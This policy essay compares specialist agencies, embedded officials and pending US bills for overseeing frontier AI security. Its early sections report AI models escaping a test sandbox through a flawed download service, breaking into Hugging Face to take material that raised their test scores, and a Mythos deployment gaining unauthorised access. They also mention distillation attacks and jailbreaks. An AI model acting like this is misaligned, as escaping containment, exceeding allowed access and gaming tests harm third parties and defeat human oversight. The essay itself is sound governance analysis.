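# Specialist agencies and embedded expertise in government oversight of AI security

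## What AI security oversight requires and where its expertise can sit

AI security is protection against severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It covers misuse of AI systems for cyber or biological attacks, theft of the systems, and systems that act outside human control. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. To oversee these companies, a government needs people who understand the technology, and it must decide where they should work. They could join a public agency that specialises in AI, sit inside the companies, advise legislators, or work for organisations outside government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under discussion in the US Congress that would place these experts differently.

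### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Anthropic held back its model Mythos in spring 2026 because it judged the cybersecurity risks from misuse too great, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. On the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. In this case, a single company decided how to respond to an attack that people feared.

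A rival can steal from a strong model without taking its weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned, by asking it millions of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese competitors of illicitly distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, later named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware. Illicit distillation can also lead to misuse, because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against, for example, helping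 to build a biological weapon.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reconstructs the clearest case of lost control, which occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, in a closed environment whose only opening was an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reached the open internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They broke in and took information that raised their scores. The immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it.

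### The jobs that make up oversight

Oversight consists of at least seven jobs: monitoring what developers build and how their systems behave, testing models, researching tests and safeguards, setting standards, approving or blocking releases, investigating incidents, and advising legislators. These jobs have different requirements, and treating them as one causes much confusion about "government expertise".

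Monitoring, testing and research need deep technical knowledge above all. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute who once audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that a connection to a download service meant the environment was not truly sealed. An overseer without her kind of training would have had little reason to question OpenAI's description. Testers can do much of this work without legal powers while a company cooperates, but they need those powers when it stops cooperating or decides for itself which models they may see.

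An investigator needs both technical skill and legal authority. When Booth wrote, the public did not know how long OpenAI's models had been running, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident, and it planned to run the promised investigation itself, with Hugging Face. Legal authority is also not enough without technical skill. Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate reports that Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves.

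Standards have a technical part and a political part. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. An engineer can estimate whether a given escape might have done that much harm. Whether the threshold should be 50 people or five is a choice about acceptable risk and the burden on companies, and a technical credential gives nobody a special right to make it. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says that the version the legislature passed would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Bores is a partisan in that fight, but his complaint is about who changed the threshold, which better engineering could not settle.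 In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups likewise demands that the federal government, rather than companies, set binding standards.

Approving or blocking a release depends most on law, because a block stops a company from using or selling what it has built. Even when the tests are good, someone must hold that power by statute and answer for its use. All three congressional bills, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara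 Jacobs.

Advising legislators requires technical knowledge but no formal authority. The adviser explains what a test result means or what a clause in a bill would do, and the elected legislator decides. In practice this division is hard to maintain, because an adviser who chooses which facts a busy legislator hears has some influence over the decision.

### Why companies know so much more than their overseers

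Every regulated industry has some information asymmetry, meaning that the overseen party knows much more than the overseer. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, argues that AI is an unusually bad case because the firms that governments would regulate hold almost all the necessary expertise. Older regulation assumed fairly stable technology and fairly visible processes, but frontier developers change their products quickly and make the important decisions in private.

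Part of the reason is where the computing power and researchers are. Hatheway reports in an opinion article that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. The computing figure covers all private owners, so it is only a rough guide to what the few frontier developers hold. Still, both resources are clearly concentrated in the private sector. Academic researchers often depend on corporate partners for computing time, which affects the questions they ask.

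The other part is access to unreleased models. The public can try a model once it is on sale, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI. An employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Outsiders checking a company's claims mostly have to rely on evidence the company produced or assessors it picked, a problem described in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

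The overseer therefore lacks both skills and facts, and fixing one shortage may not fix the other. A skilled tester in a government laboratory cannot assess a model she does not know exists, while an official embedded at the company with access to every meeting may see evidence of danger and fail to recognise it. Even being inside the company has limits, because developers do not always know what their own systems are doing. Anthropic learned that an internal deployment of Mythos had gained unauthorised access when one of its researchers, who was out at lunch, received an email from the model.

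Hatheway compares AI with medicines, where companies run clinical trials under a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration sets. The comparison is useful because the agency leaves much of the testing to the companies but controls the terms on which they produce evidence, a point she does not dwell on. A government could in principle narrow the gap in AI the same way. It would need fewer experts than if it repeated every test, but enough to write the terms and notice when a company was evading them.

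Depending on companies for facts can also lead to regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. A company can cause this without bribery, by sharing information selectively or overwhelming officials with it, until they see the problem much as the company does.

### Four places for the experts

A specialist agency is a public body whose main job is to monitor, test and study advanced AI, with or without power to enforce rules. Examples include the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

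Experts could instead work on company premises. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Testing before internal deployment matters after July, since a model can do damage before the company offers it to customers.

In a legislature, technical staff would work for individual members, committees or a shared advisory office. Outside bodies include universities, campaign groups, industry-funded organisations and third-party evaluators, which test models or audit safety practices independently of both government and the developer. The non-profit METR, for instance, tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. It also accepts computing credits from laboratories it works with, and such support can give people reason to distrust an evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi,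 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

| Where the experts work | Jobs they could do | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist agency | Monitoring, testing, research, technical standards, investigations; approving or blocking releases if the law allows | Access to unreleased models; legal powers from the legislature |
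| Company site | Monitoring, testing before internal use, early investigation of incidents | A public body to report to and to act on their findings |
| Legislature | Advising on bills and budgets; preparing questions for agencies and companies | Facts and test results from people with access to models |
| Outside body | Testing, research, audits, proposals for standards | Access by consent or by law; a public authority to enforce |

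No row covers everything, and the bills before Congress all combine several. They differ most on who runs the tests. SAFE would have government staff run them on site, while MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations backed by a regulator. Meanwhile, the White House is pressing companies to use outside auditors without waiting for a statute. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire them.

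### Two meanings of "embedded"

People use "embedded" for two very different arrangements. An embedded official is a public official who works continuously inside or alongside a company or development project, with access to its staff and information, as the SAFE evaluators would. People also use the word for experts placed in government. Horizon is launching a fellowship to move experienced technical and policy people quickly into federal offices that lack them. Similar placements can put experts on the staff of elected politicians.

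Von Knebel treats secondments, which are temporary moves between sectors, as a single mechanism that can build expertise but raises concerns about a revolving door. Singapore runs them in both directions, with civil servants rotating through companies and industry staff taking government posts. For AI security, it is better to consider the two directions separately. An official placed in a company risks capture because, although she answers to the state, she works every day with people whose help she needs and whose work she may come to admire. An expert placed in a political office may have no ties to industry, but he may exert undue influence by substituting his own preferences for those of the official and the voters without their knowledge or agreement. The remedies also differ. Moving supervisors between companies every few years could weaken their loyalty to those companies, but it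 would not help when a senator trusts an adviser too much.

### Concentrated or dispersed

The argument over where government should keep its AI experts predates today's frontier models. When Brundage and Bryson wrote, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was saying it was much too early to think about regulation. They replied that governments already had an AI policy, scattered across rules on drones, driverless cars, patents and research funding, and that few officials understood the technology well enough to carry that policy out. They saw two separate weaknesses. The government's experts were spread across many agencies, and there were too few of them in total.

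They favored concentrating expertise only in part. They thought some dispersion "inevitable and desirable", because many agencies deal with questions that involve AI. But they backed a version of the legal scholar Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, widened to cover AI, which would coordinate policy and build knowledge faster than separate departments could. They also recognized that a new agency would not fix the shortage of experts by itself, because industry paid far more and slow hiring rules put people off. They pointed to ARPA-E, an energy research agency whose founding law lets it hire quickly at competitive salaries.

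Ten years later the American arrangement is still widely dispersed. Horizon describes a mid-2026 executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI helps to find, and it works with the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, on a classified test of models' hacking ability. The order gave CAISSI, under its earlier name, only a consulting role. OpenAI was among the companies that wanted a civilian body to lead the evaluations. The staff shortage also persists, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

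This dispersion follows partly from which danger arrived first. The Treasury had almost no part in AI policy until Mythos made officials worry about banks. If the next alarm concerns biology, as the former White House adviser Dean Ball expects and many others doubt, different departments will need help at short notice. Each could use a few people who know both AI and its own field. Testing a frontier model, by contrast, takes a sizeable team, secure computers and a standing relationship with the developer, and a government short of experts would struggle to assemble all that more than once or twice. That favours concentrating the testers while spreading advisers across departments, with a central body large enough to lend people out, much as NASA did for the Toyota investigation.

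## The case for a specialist government agency

Supporters of a specialist agency argue that few people can test frontier models, so if a government can assemble only one or two capable teams, it should keep them together, pay them well and give them a permanent home. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) made this case when CAISSI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was a temporary office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. A new administration had just ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies. Brookings wanted Congress to write the office into law and staff it with "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts". The office was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most of the proposals below use, and then CAISSI.

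### What one agency can do

An agency that tests every developer's models can compare them. In November 2024 the institute published its tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. It compared the results with those of OpenAI's models and the previous Claude. It also found that publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, worked on the new version. A month later it published similar comparisons for OpenAI's o1. A developer would struggle to make these comparisons itself, because its rivals do not share their unreleased models.

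Brookings cites facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017, companies have voluntarily submitted their algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races, and buyers use the rankings. This is a good argument for a trusted public laboratory, but a weaker one for expecting frontier models to be as easy to rank. There is a right answer to whether two photographs show the same person, but researchers have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to escape control.

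*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, lists institutional memory as another advantage. A team that tested last year's models knows which tests have become too easy and which company's assurances held up. Scattered testers on short contracts take that knowledge with them when they leave. SCSP also expects a single agency to catch problems that fall between departments. One example is the use of AI systems to help build their own successors, which is not obviously a matter for the banking, health or defence authorities. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would give CAISSI the job of tracking this kind of development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a response to a statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees.

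Secrecy is another reason to concentrate testing in one agency. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester may need to know which details real weapon-makers find hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, gives access to classified intelligence and secure computers as a central reason for the government to run evaluations. One cleared team in one secure building is easier to protect than ten teams in separate buildings. But Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. She thinks getting secret material to the testers could be much harder than collecting it. A new agency would not remove that difficulty, but it would give the intelligence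 services a single place to send the material.

Supporters also want the public to know whom to hold responsible. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the campaign coalition's blueprint, criticizes the Trump administration for "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Without stated criteria, a company cannot know what it has to prove, and voters cannot tell whether officials blocked a model for good reasons. A statute could name the official who decides, list the grounds for blocking a release, and let the company challenge the decision in court. Since the choice in late 2026 is between blocking under written rules and blocking without them, this is probably the most underrated part of the case, because it applies even to people who think the government intervenes too much.

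### Where to put it and how to staff it

SCSP compares three possible homes for AI oversight. A standalone agency could adapt quickly and look across every sector, but it would take money and time to build and might struggle to recruit. An office in an existing department could use that department's staff, budget and legal powers, but it might also inherit a narrow view of its mission, and it could become a rubber stamp if it had to work through other regulators. A White House unit could mediate between departments as a neutral party, but it could not regulate directly and would have little power over independent agencies.

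Most American proposals place the experts in the Commerce Department, but they differ on how senior their position there should be. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of enactment. OpenAI would have CAISSI's director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. NIST suits an agency that relies on companies' goodwill, because it is used to measuring products that companies bring to it voluntarily. A director who reports to the secretary can get other departments to respond, but is also closer to politics.

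Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would use the Department of Energy instead. It runs the national laboratories, which already have nuclear weapons scientists, powerful computers and long practice in keeping secrets. Using them would address much of Khan's concern about classified material. But CAISSI already has working relationships with the developers, and a department accustomed to secrecy might publish less of what it finds. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

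SCSP considers four ways to staff the office. It says permanent employees build the most capacity and have the fewest conflicts of interest, but they are expensive and can lose touch with the private sector. Visiting fellows from companies and universities bring fresh skills at lower cost, but a company might hesitate to submit its model to an examiner who could soon work for a competitor. Part-time contractors raise similar conflicts, and there may be too few of them. The fourth option is a small core of officials backed by a federally funded research centre, a semi-permanent body outside the civil service. This would reduce conflicts, but it might not save money, and the centre would still have to compete for talent.

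OpenAI favours temporary "tours of duty" in government, along with fast hiring and competitive pay. The best argument for a specialist agency is its institutional memory, so these tours seem useful as a supplement to permanent staff but a poor basis for staffing the agency. If the people who understand a developer's earlier models leave every two years, the agency loses much of its advantage.

### Research body or regulator

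Supporters of a specialist agency disagree about whether it should have enforcement powers. One option is a research body like UK AISI, which tests AI models and publishes methods but cannot enforce anything. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have written CAISSI into law to develop voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security. Brookings also envisioned voluntary testing, and expected companies to take part because corporate customers want reliable products and would take notice of the results.

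Defenders of the British model argue that UK AISI would lose the cooperation its work depends on if it became a regulator. Good testing requires early versions of models, time with the engineers who built them and frank accounts of what went wrong, and a statute can specify only some of this in advance. An engineer may talk freely to a visiting scientist, but if that scientist can recommend a fine, the company's lawyers will want to be in the room and the company will tend to hand over only what the law requires. Britain also has reason to be cautious because most frontier developers are American. A company that disliked a British regulator could release its model elsewhere first and give British testers no earlier access than anyone else.

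There is some evidence that voluntary access can work. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, though no law required it. The institute's comparisons of Claude and o1 followed within months.

Supporters of an agency reply that a company can ignore findings that carry no authority. OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024, and the institute published its "pre-deployment" evaluation 13 days later. OpenAI may well have seen the results before the release, but the public had not, and the institute could not have delayed the release even if the results had been alarming. Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge, in an analysis that Trahan's office circulated, wants "real rules, not voluntary guardrails" that apply during development, before deployment and afterwards. Voluntary testing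 also misses the developers that most need it, because a careless company can decline. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomes the idea of independent monitors in AI companies but likewise thinks only a law can make every company accept them.

How much goodwill a regulator would lose is uncertain. Companies may cooperate with a weak body partly to persuade legislators that they do not need a strong one. If so, the threat of regulation produces some of the cooperation that opponents of regulation attribute to not having it. The British argument still has force for less formal kinds of help, because a court cannot make an engineer help sincerely.

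ARI would have a regulator set binding minimum standards and impose penalties, while CAISSI separately supplied technical analysis. Under ARI's proposal, an accredited outside body could eventually help check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan. But the government could never delegate the judgement of whether the plan is good enough, because that judgement shapes the next round of rules.

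Separation spares the scientists from deciding punishments and lets them criticise the regulator's standards. It probably does less to protect companies' candour than its supporters hope, because developers would know that CAISSI's analysis reached the regulator. A law could forbid CAISSI from passing on what it learned, but then the regulator might miss the most important evidence. Separation also requires either two groups of experts or a regulator that depends heavily on another body's experts. The second is more likely in a country short of AI testers, and it may be tolerable if the regulator keeps enough technical staff to question what it receives.

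### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's blueprint combines elements of both approaches. Congress would first make CAISSI permanent and give it money, staff and secure computers. Once CAISSI had the capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISSI would assess what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISSI missed a legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

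Khan objects that such a test binds companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose the law allowed 30 days and CAISSI could run two evaluations at once. If five developers submitted models in the same month, three could legally go on sale untested. An administration or Congress that disliked the test could undermine it by cutting CAISSI's budget, without repealing the law. Capacity would also affect when the compulsory scheme began, because OpenAI would not start it until CAISSI was ready, and someone would have to decide when that was.

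OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. Without a deadline, an underfunded agency could hold up a harmless product indefinitely, and a company should not suffer because the government failed to hire. Publishing the agency's advice also puts some pressure on developers, since one that released a model against that advice would have a hard time in court if the model then caused the harm CAISSI had described. But if CAISSI misses the deadline, there is no advice to publish. Khan also notes that the blueprint mentions liability for severe harm only as a principle, without the legal standard that would make a company fear it.

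When the agency is overworked, OpenAI's rule exposes the public to the risk of an untested model, while a licensing rule makes the company wait until the agency approves the model. Having to wait gives companies a reason to support a well-funded agency, but also a reason to press tired examiners to approve models without enough scrutiny. OpenAI's rule would be sensible for ordinary products. It looks hard to defend for models that might help with a biological attack, unless the agency can extend the deadline when early results are worrying.

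The blueprint also leaves a gap in timing. Its compulsory test would come before public release, and its proposed duty to report incidents covers deployed models. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, a month after the company published the blueprint, and it seems neither provision would have caught the attack. The blueprint also proposes periodic outside assessments that would cover powerful models in internal use, but these would give officials a general view and would not necessarily reveal a particular escape.

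Khan also doubts that the agency could yet measure what OpenAI wants it to measure. No one has settled how to test for loss of control or for progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI proposes that CAISSI develop the methods with the companies and others. Khan accepts that this may be the quickest route, but the government could also acquire the skills and work alone. She warns more broadly that an agency that keeps revising its own standards stays open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". Formal rulemaking, with public comment and written reasons, slows revision but makes that influence easier to see.

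### Three versions of the agency in Congress

The three congressional bills all go further than OpenAI because each includes a power to block dangerous models, but they would create very different agencies to use it.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Trahan's revision; the July version is in House committee | Schiff introduced it in the Senate on December 3 | Discussion draft |
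| What the agency learns | Safety plans, incident reports and audits under the July text | Independent assessments before release | Safety plans and incident reports, plus the government's own tests |
| Who sets the standards | Developers, mostly; no binding federal safety standards | The regulator, through its approval decisions | The government |
| What the government may block | Models it finds dangerous | Any advanced model without approval | Dangerous models, before internal or external deployment |
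| When powers begin | Main rules due in 180 days under the July text | Approval needed before each release | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public history. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with larger revenues and AI spending. Large developers would publish a safety plan, undergo an annual audit and report risks arising from internal use. All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These include any loss of control, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, even though it fell far below the state laws' thresholds. This broader reporting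 would be a substantial improvement for an agency trying to learn from near misses.

The same text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it carefully limits that power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Under ARI's proposal, emergency orders would lapse after only 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

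Under the July FRONTIER text and the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary, a politician, issues emergency orders, rather than the head of the specialist office. This division is sensible if blocking a model is a political decision informed by technical advice. But a highly competent agency could warn of a disaster and the Secretary could still do nothing. To guard against this, legislators could require the Secretary to answer such warnings in writing, or require that the warnings go to Congress at the same time.

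Trahan's revision keeps independent verification organisations and drops the July version's ban on new state rules for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues point out that it is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The agency would therefore know a lot about each company's promises but have limited power to demand better ones before a danger became acute.

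The MONITOR Act would reverse the usual burden of proof. No advanced model could be released without approval, so the regulator would not have to prove an emergency before blocking one. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would appeal to critics of blocking without written rules, but the agency would also have to decide every case, including the many in which nothing is wrong. Outside testers would reduce the workload, but the regulator would still need staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

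The SAFE AI Act would give its agency the most to do. Besides the on-site testing, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISSI could require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and stay within them. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as enough to stop fully automated AI research. Enforcing those limits would also require a dependable measure of capability growth, the kind of measurement that Khan finds missing. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the sponsors describe the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed, and they were still asking experts for comments when they released an outline in November.

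None of the three is close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the July version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will have to start again. The texts are best read as competing designs, and their details will change.

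### Cost, delay and sector knowledge

SCSP expects a new agency to cost more than an office in an existing department, but the proposed budget is small compared with what the industry spends. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029. The July FRONTIER text reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. That averages about $3.3 billion a year, so CAISSI's budget would be about 3 percent of what a company at the threshold spends. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so the agency would not need thousands of inspectors, as oversight of restaurants or factories does. It would need expensive staff and computers, and spending too little on them could waste the rest of the budget and burden companies with a process that fails to find anything.

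Legislators can also give a new office too few resources for its duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the July bill created the new Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill gave the office no budget or special hiring power, although the Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license the verification organisations and review confidential reports. The bill also did not mention CAISSI. The Commerce Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The post also expresses doubt that CAISSI would do the job well, but a new office would first have to find a leader and staff after the 180-day deadline had started running.

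That example makes the objection about slowness hard to dismiss. AI may change a great deal during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. Supporters can answer that an agency could acquire its powers in stages. CAISSI already exists, emergency powers could start immediately, and binding standards could follow as the science improves. Khan's main fear about OpenAI's plan is that Congress would cancel working state laws, such as California's SB 53, before the federal replacement could function. The bills from late 2026 avoid much of this danger because none of them overrides stronger state laws, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules for longer.

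One worry about a specialist agency is that AI specialists would take decisions away from people who understand medicine, banking or power grids. That worry is well founded for AI applications, which SCSP had in mind when it wrote its memo. A hospital regulator knows far better than an AI tester what happens when a diagnostic tool misses a tumour. But a general-purpose model can both write hospital software and search for flaws in a bank's network, and no sector regulator is responsible for the whole of it. A specialist agency can test the model and leave its uses to the existing regulators.

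This division will not always be clear. Testers who find that a model can disable a power station's safety controls need engineers to tell them whether the attack would work on a real one. OpenAI's proposal would direct the national security and scientific departments to lend people and data to CAISSI for such cases, and ARI's would let several agencies supplement a team led by Commerce. The agency also has to lend people to the sector regulators, or they will learn about dangerous capabilities only from its published reports. Both kinds of lending depend on other departments having people to spare, so a specialist agency works best if the government has not stripped those departments of expertise to create it.

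## The case for placing officials inside AI development

A specialist agency that tests a model just before release sees the result of choices the developer made months earlier. Some people therefore want officials to be present while the developer is making those choices. Their argument often starts with *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy.

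### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge noticed that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, other things have come to depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Car makers designed engines for the fuel that lead made possible, and refineries invested in producing it. A government that later wanted to remove the lead also had to deal with those engines and refineries.

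Frontier AI has the same problem on a shorter timescale. While a developer is still planning how much access a new model will have to the company's computers, it can change the plan in an afternoon. Once most of its engineers depend on the model, restricting that access would disrupt the whole company. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can take them back.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, and he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could easily correct as they learned more. Placing officials inside companies is a different remedy. An official who works beside the engineers can learn what they have learned months before the public does, when changes are still easy to make, even though she cannot predict the future any better than they can. Von Knebel suggests that only people close to frontier development may be able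 to anticipate some of the new risks. In that case, officials outside the companies would learn of some dangers late and miss others entirely.

### Taking part in order to learn

An official can be close to development without having any power over it. Erik Fisher, an American social researcher, developed one such approach, "midstream modulation", in the 2000s, when he joined a University of Colorado engineering laboratory working on nanotechnology. Governments usually act upstream, when they decide which research to fund, or downstream, when they regulate finished products. Fisher worked between these stages, while researchers were making small daily choices about materials and methods. He regularly asked them what decision they were facing, what considerations mattered, what alternatives they had and what might result. Researchers often hadn't noticed they were making a choice, and the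 questions led some of them to reconsider. Fisher later ran a programme that placed other social researchers in laboratories in several countries.

An AI version would teach an official a lot about how engineers make decisions, and it might improve a few of those decisions. But it depends on researchers who have time to think and are free to change course. An engineer rushing to finish a model could find an official's question interesting and carry on as before, and the official would have no way to stop her.

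A secondment gives an official a job inside the company for a year or two. She learns which internal tests the engineers trust and who decides when a model is ready. But she has no right to see documents the company would rather withhold, and her knowledge starts to go out of date when she returns to government. Exchanges in the other direction do not replace secondments, because they bring new skills into government without showing officials what any developer is doing now. Canada's exchange programme, von Knebel notes, aims to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into the public service.

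In joint testing, officials and company staff examine an unreleased model together. OpenAI lists developers' existing testing partnerships with CAISSI among the building blocks of a federal safety system. Officials work directly with the model, which a secondment may not allow. However, they see only the model the company provides, and only during the test.

Regulatory sandboxes let companies try new products under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered them in 2016 for financial technology. According to von Knebel, they give regulators practical experience and direct contact with innovators, but a programme can cost six figures or more, may favour the companies that take part, and often ends before the regulator has absorbed what it learned. Sandboxes also have a particular weakness when used for AI security in the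 United States, because regulators persuade companies to join by offering relief from rules, and frontier developers face few binding federal rules that they would want relaxed.

All these arrangements can start without a new law, and they would be good training for future supervisors. But in each, the company decides how much to show and can end the visit. Von Knebel also warns that temporary access can make a government more dependent on industry if it uses the access instead of building up its own staff.

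### Supervision with power

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills proposes a much stronger approach, taken from banking. A statute would forbid companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. They would have discretion to give informal advice, require a change, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence.

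This is a fairly direct answer to Collingridge, because the government would not have to write detailed rules while it was still ignorant. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports from each developer and spreading good safety practices between companies. They would use the harsher powers only if they found serious risks. Wills also wants supervisors to influence the order in which developers release new capabilities, so that critical institutions have time to prepare. A supervisor who had followed the tests of Mythos, for example, could have warned the Treasury before Anthropic announced the model.

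In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only in industries where no other form of regulation can do the job, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could actually achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all these conditions. The last condition is the hardest to establish in advance because it depends on whether the government can hire people who understand what they are inspecting.

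Michael Bennett builds on this proposal with "dedicated continuous supervision". "Continuous" means that a standing team has broad rights to information about one company, instead of inspecting it from time to time. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The supervisors also make unscheduled checks and meet regularly with everyone from directors to specialists, where they can ask questions that a standard form would not include, such as how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. "Dedicated" means that the same people follow one company for long enough to learn its systems, its habits and who matters in it. Both sides expect to keep dealing with each other, which gives the company a reason to be open and the supervisors a reason to keep their demands sensible.

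Bennett thinks people pay too much attention to whether supervisors work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at power plants because so much of what they inspect is physical. British bank regulators mostly work from their own offices, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank regulators, tends to station staff at the banks. He expects AI supervision to resemble bank supervision, with supervisors working remotely except when they need to examine the inside of a model. An embedded official would then depend more on rights of access than on being based at the company.

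According to Bennett, only finance and nuclear power have the full version of this system. Companies in both industries could game fixed reports, their operations are hard to understand from outside, conditions can worsen quickly, and accidents can do great damage. Both industries also have few enough companies for regulators to watch each one closely. He sees the same features in frontier AI, although he admits that the older systems may owe as much to politics as to good design.

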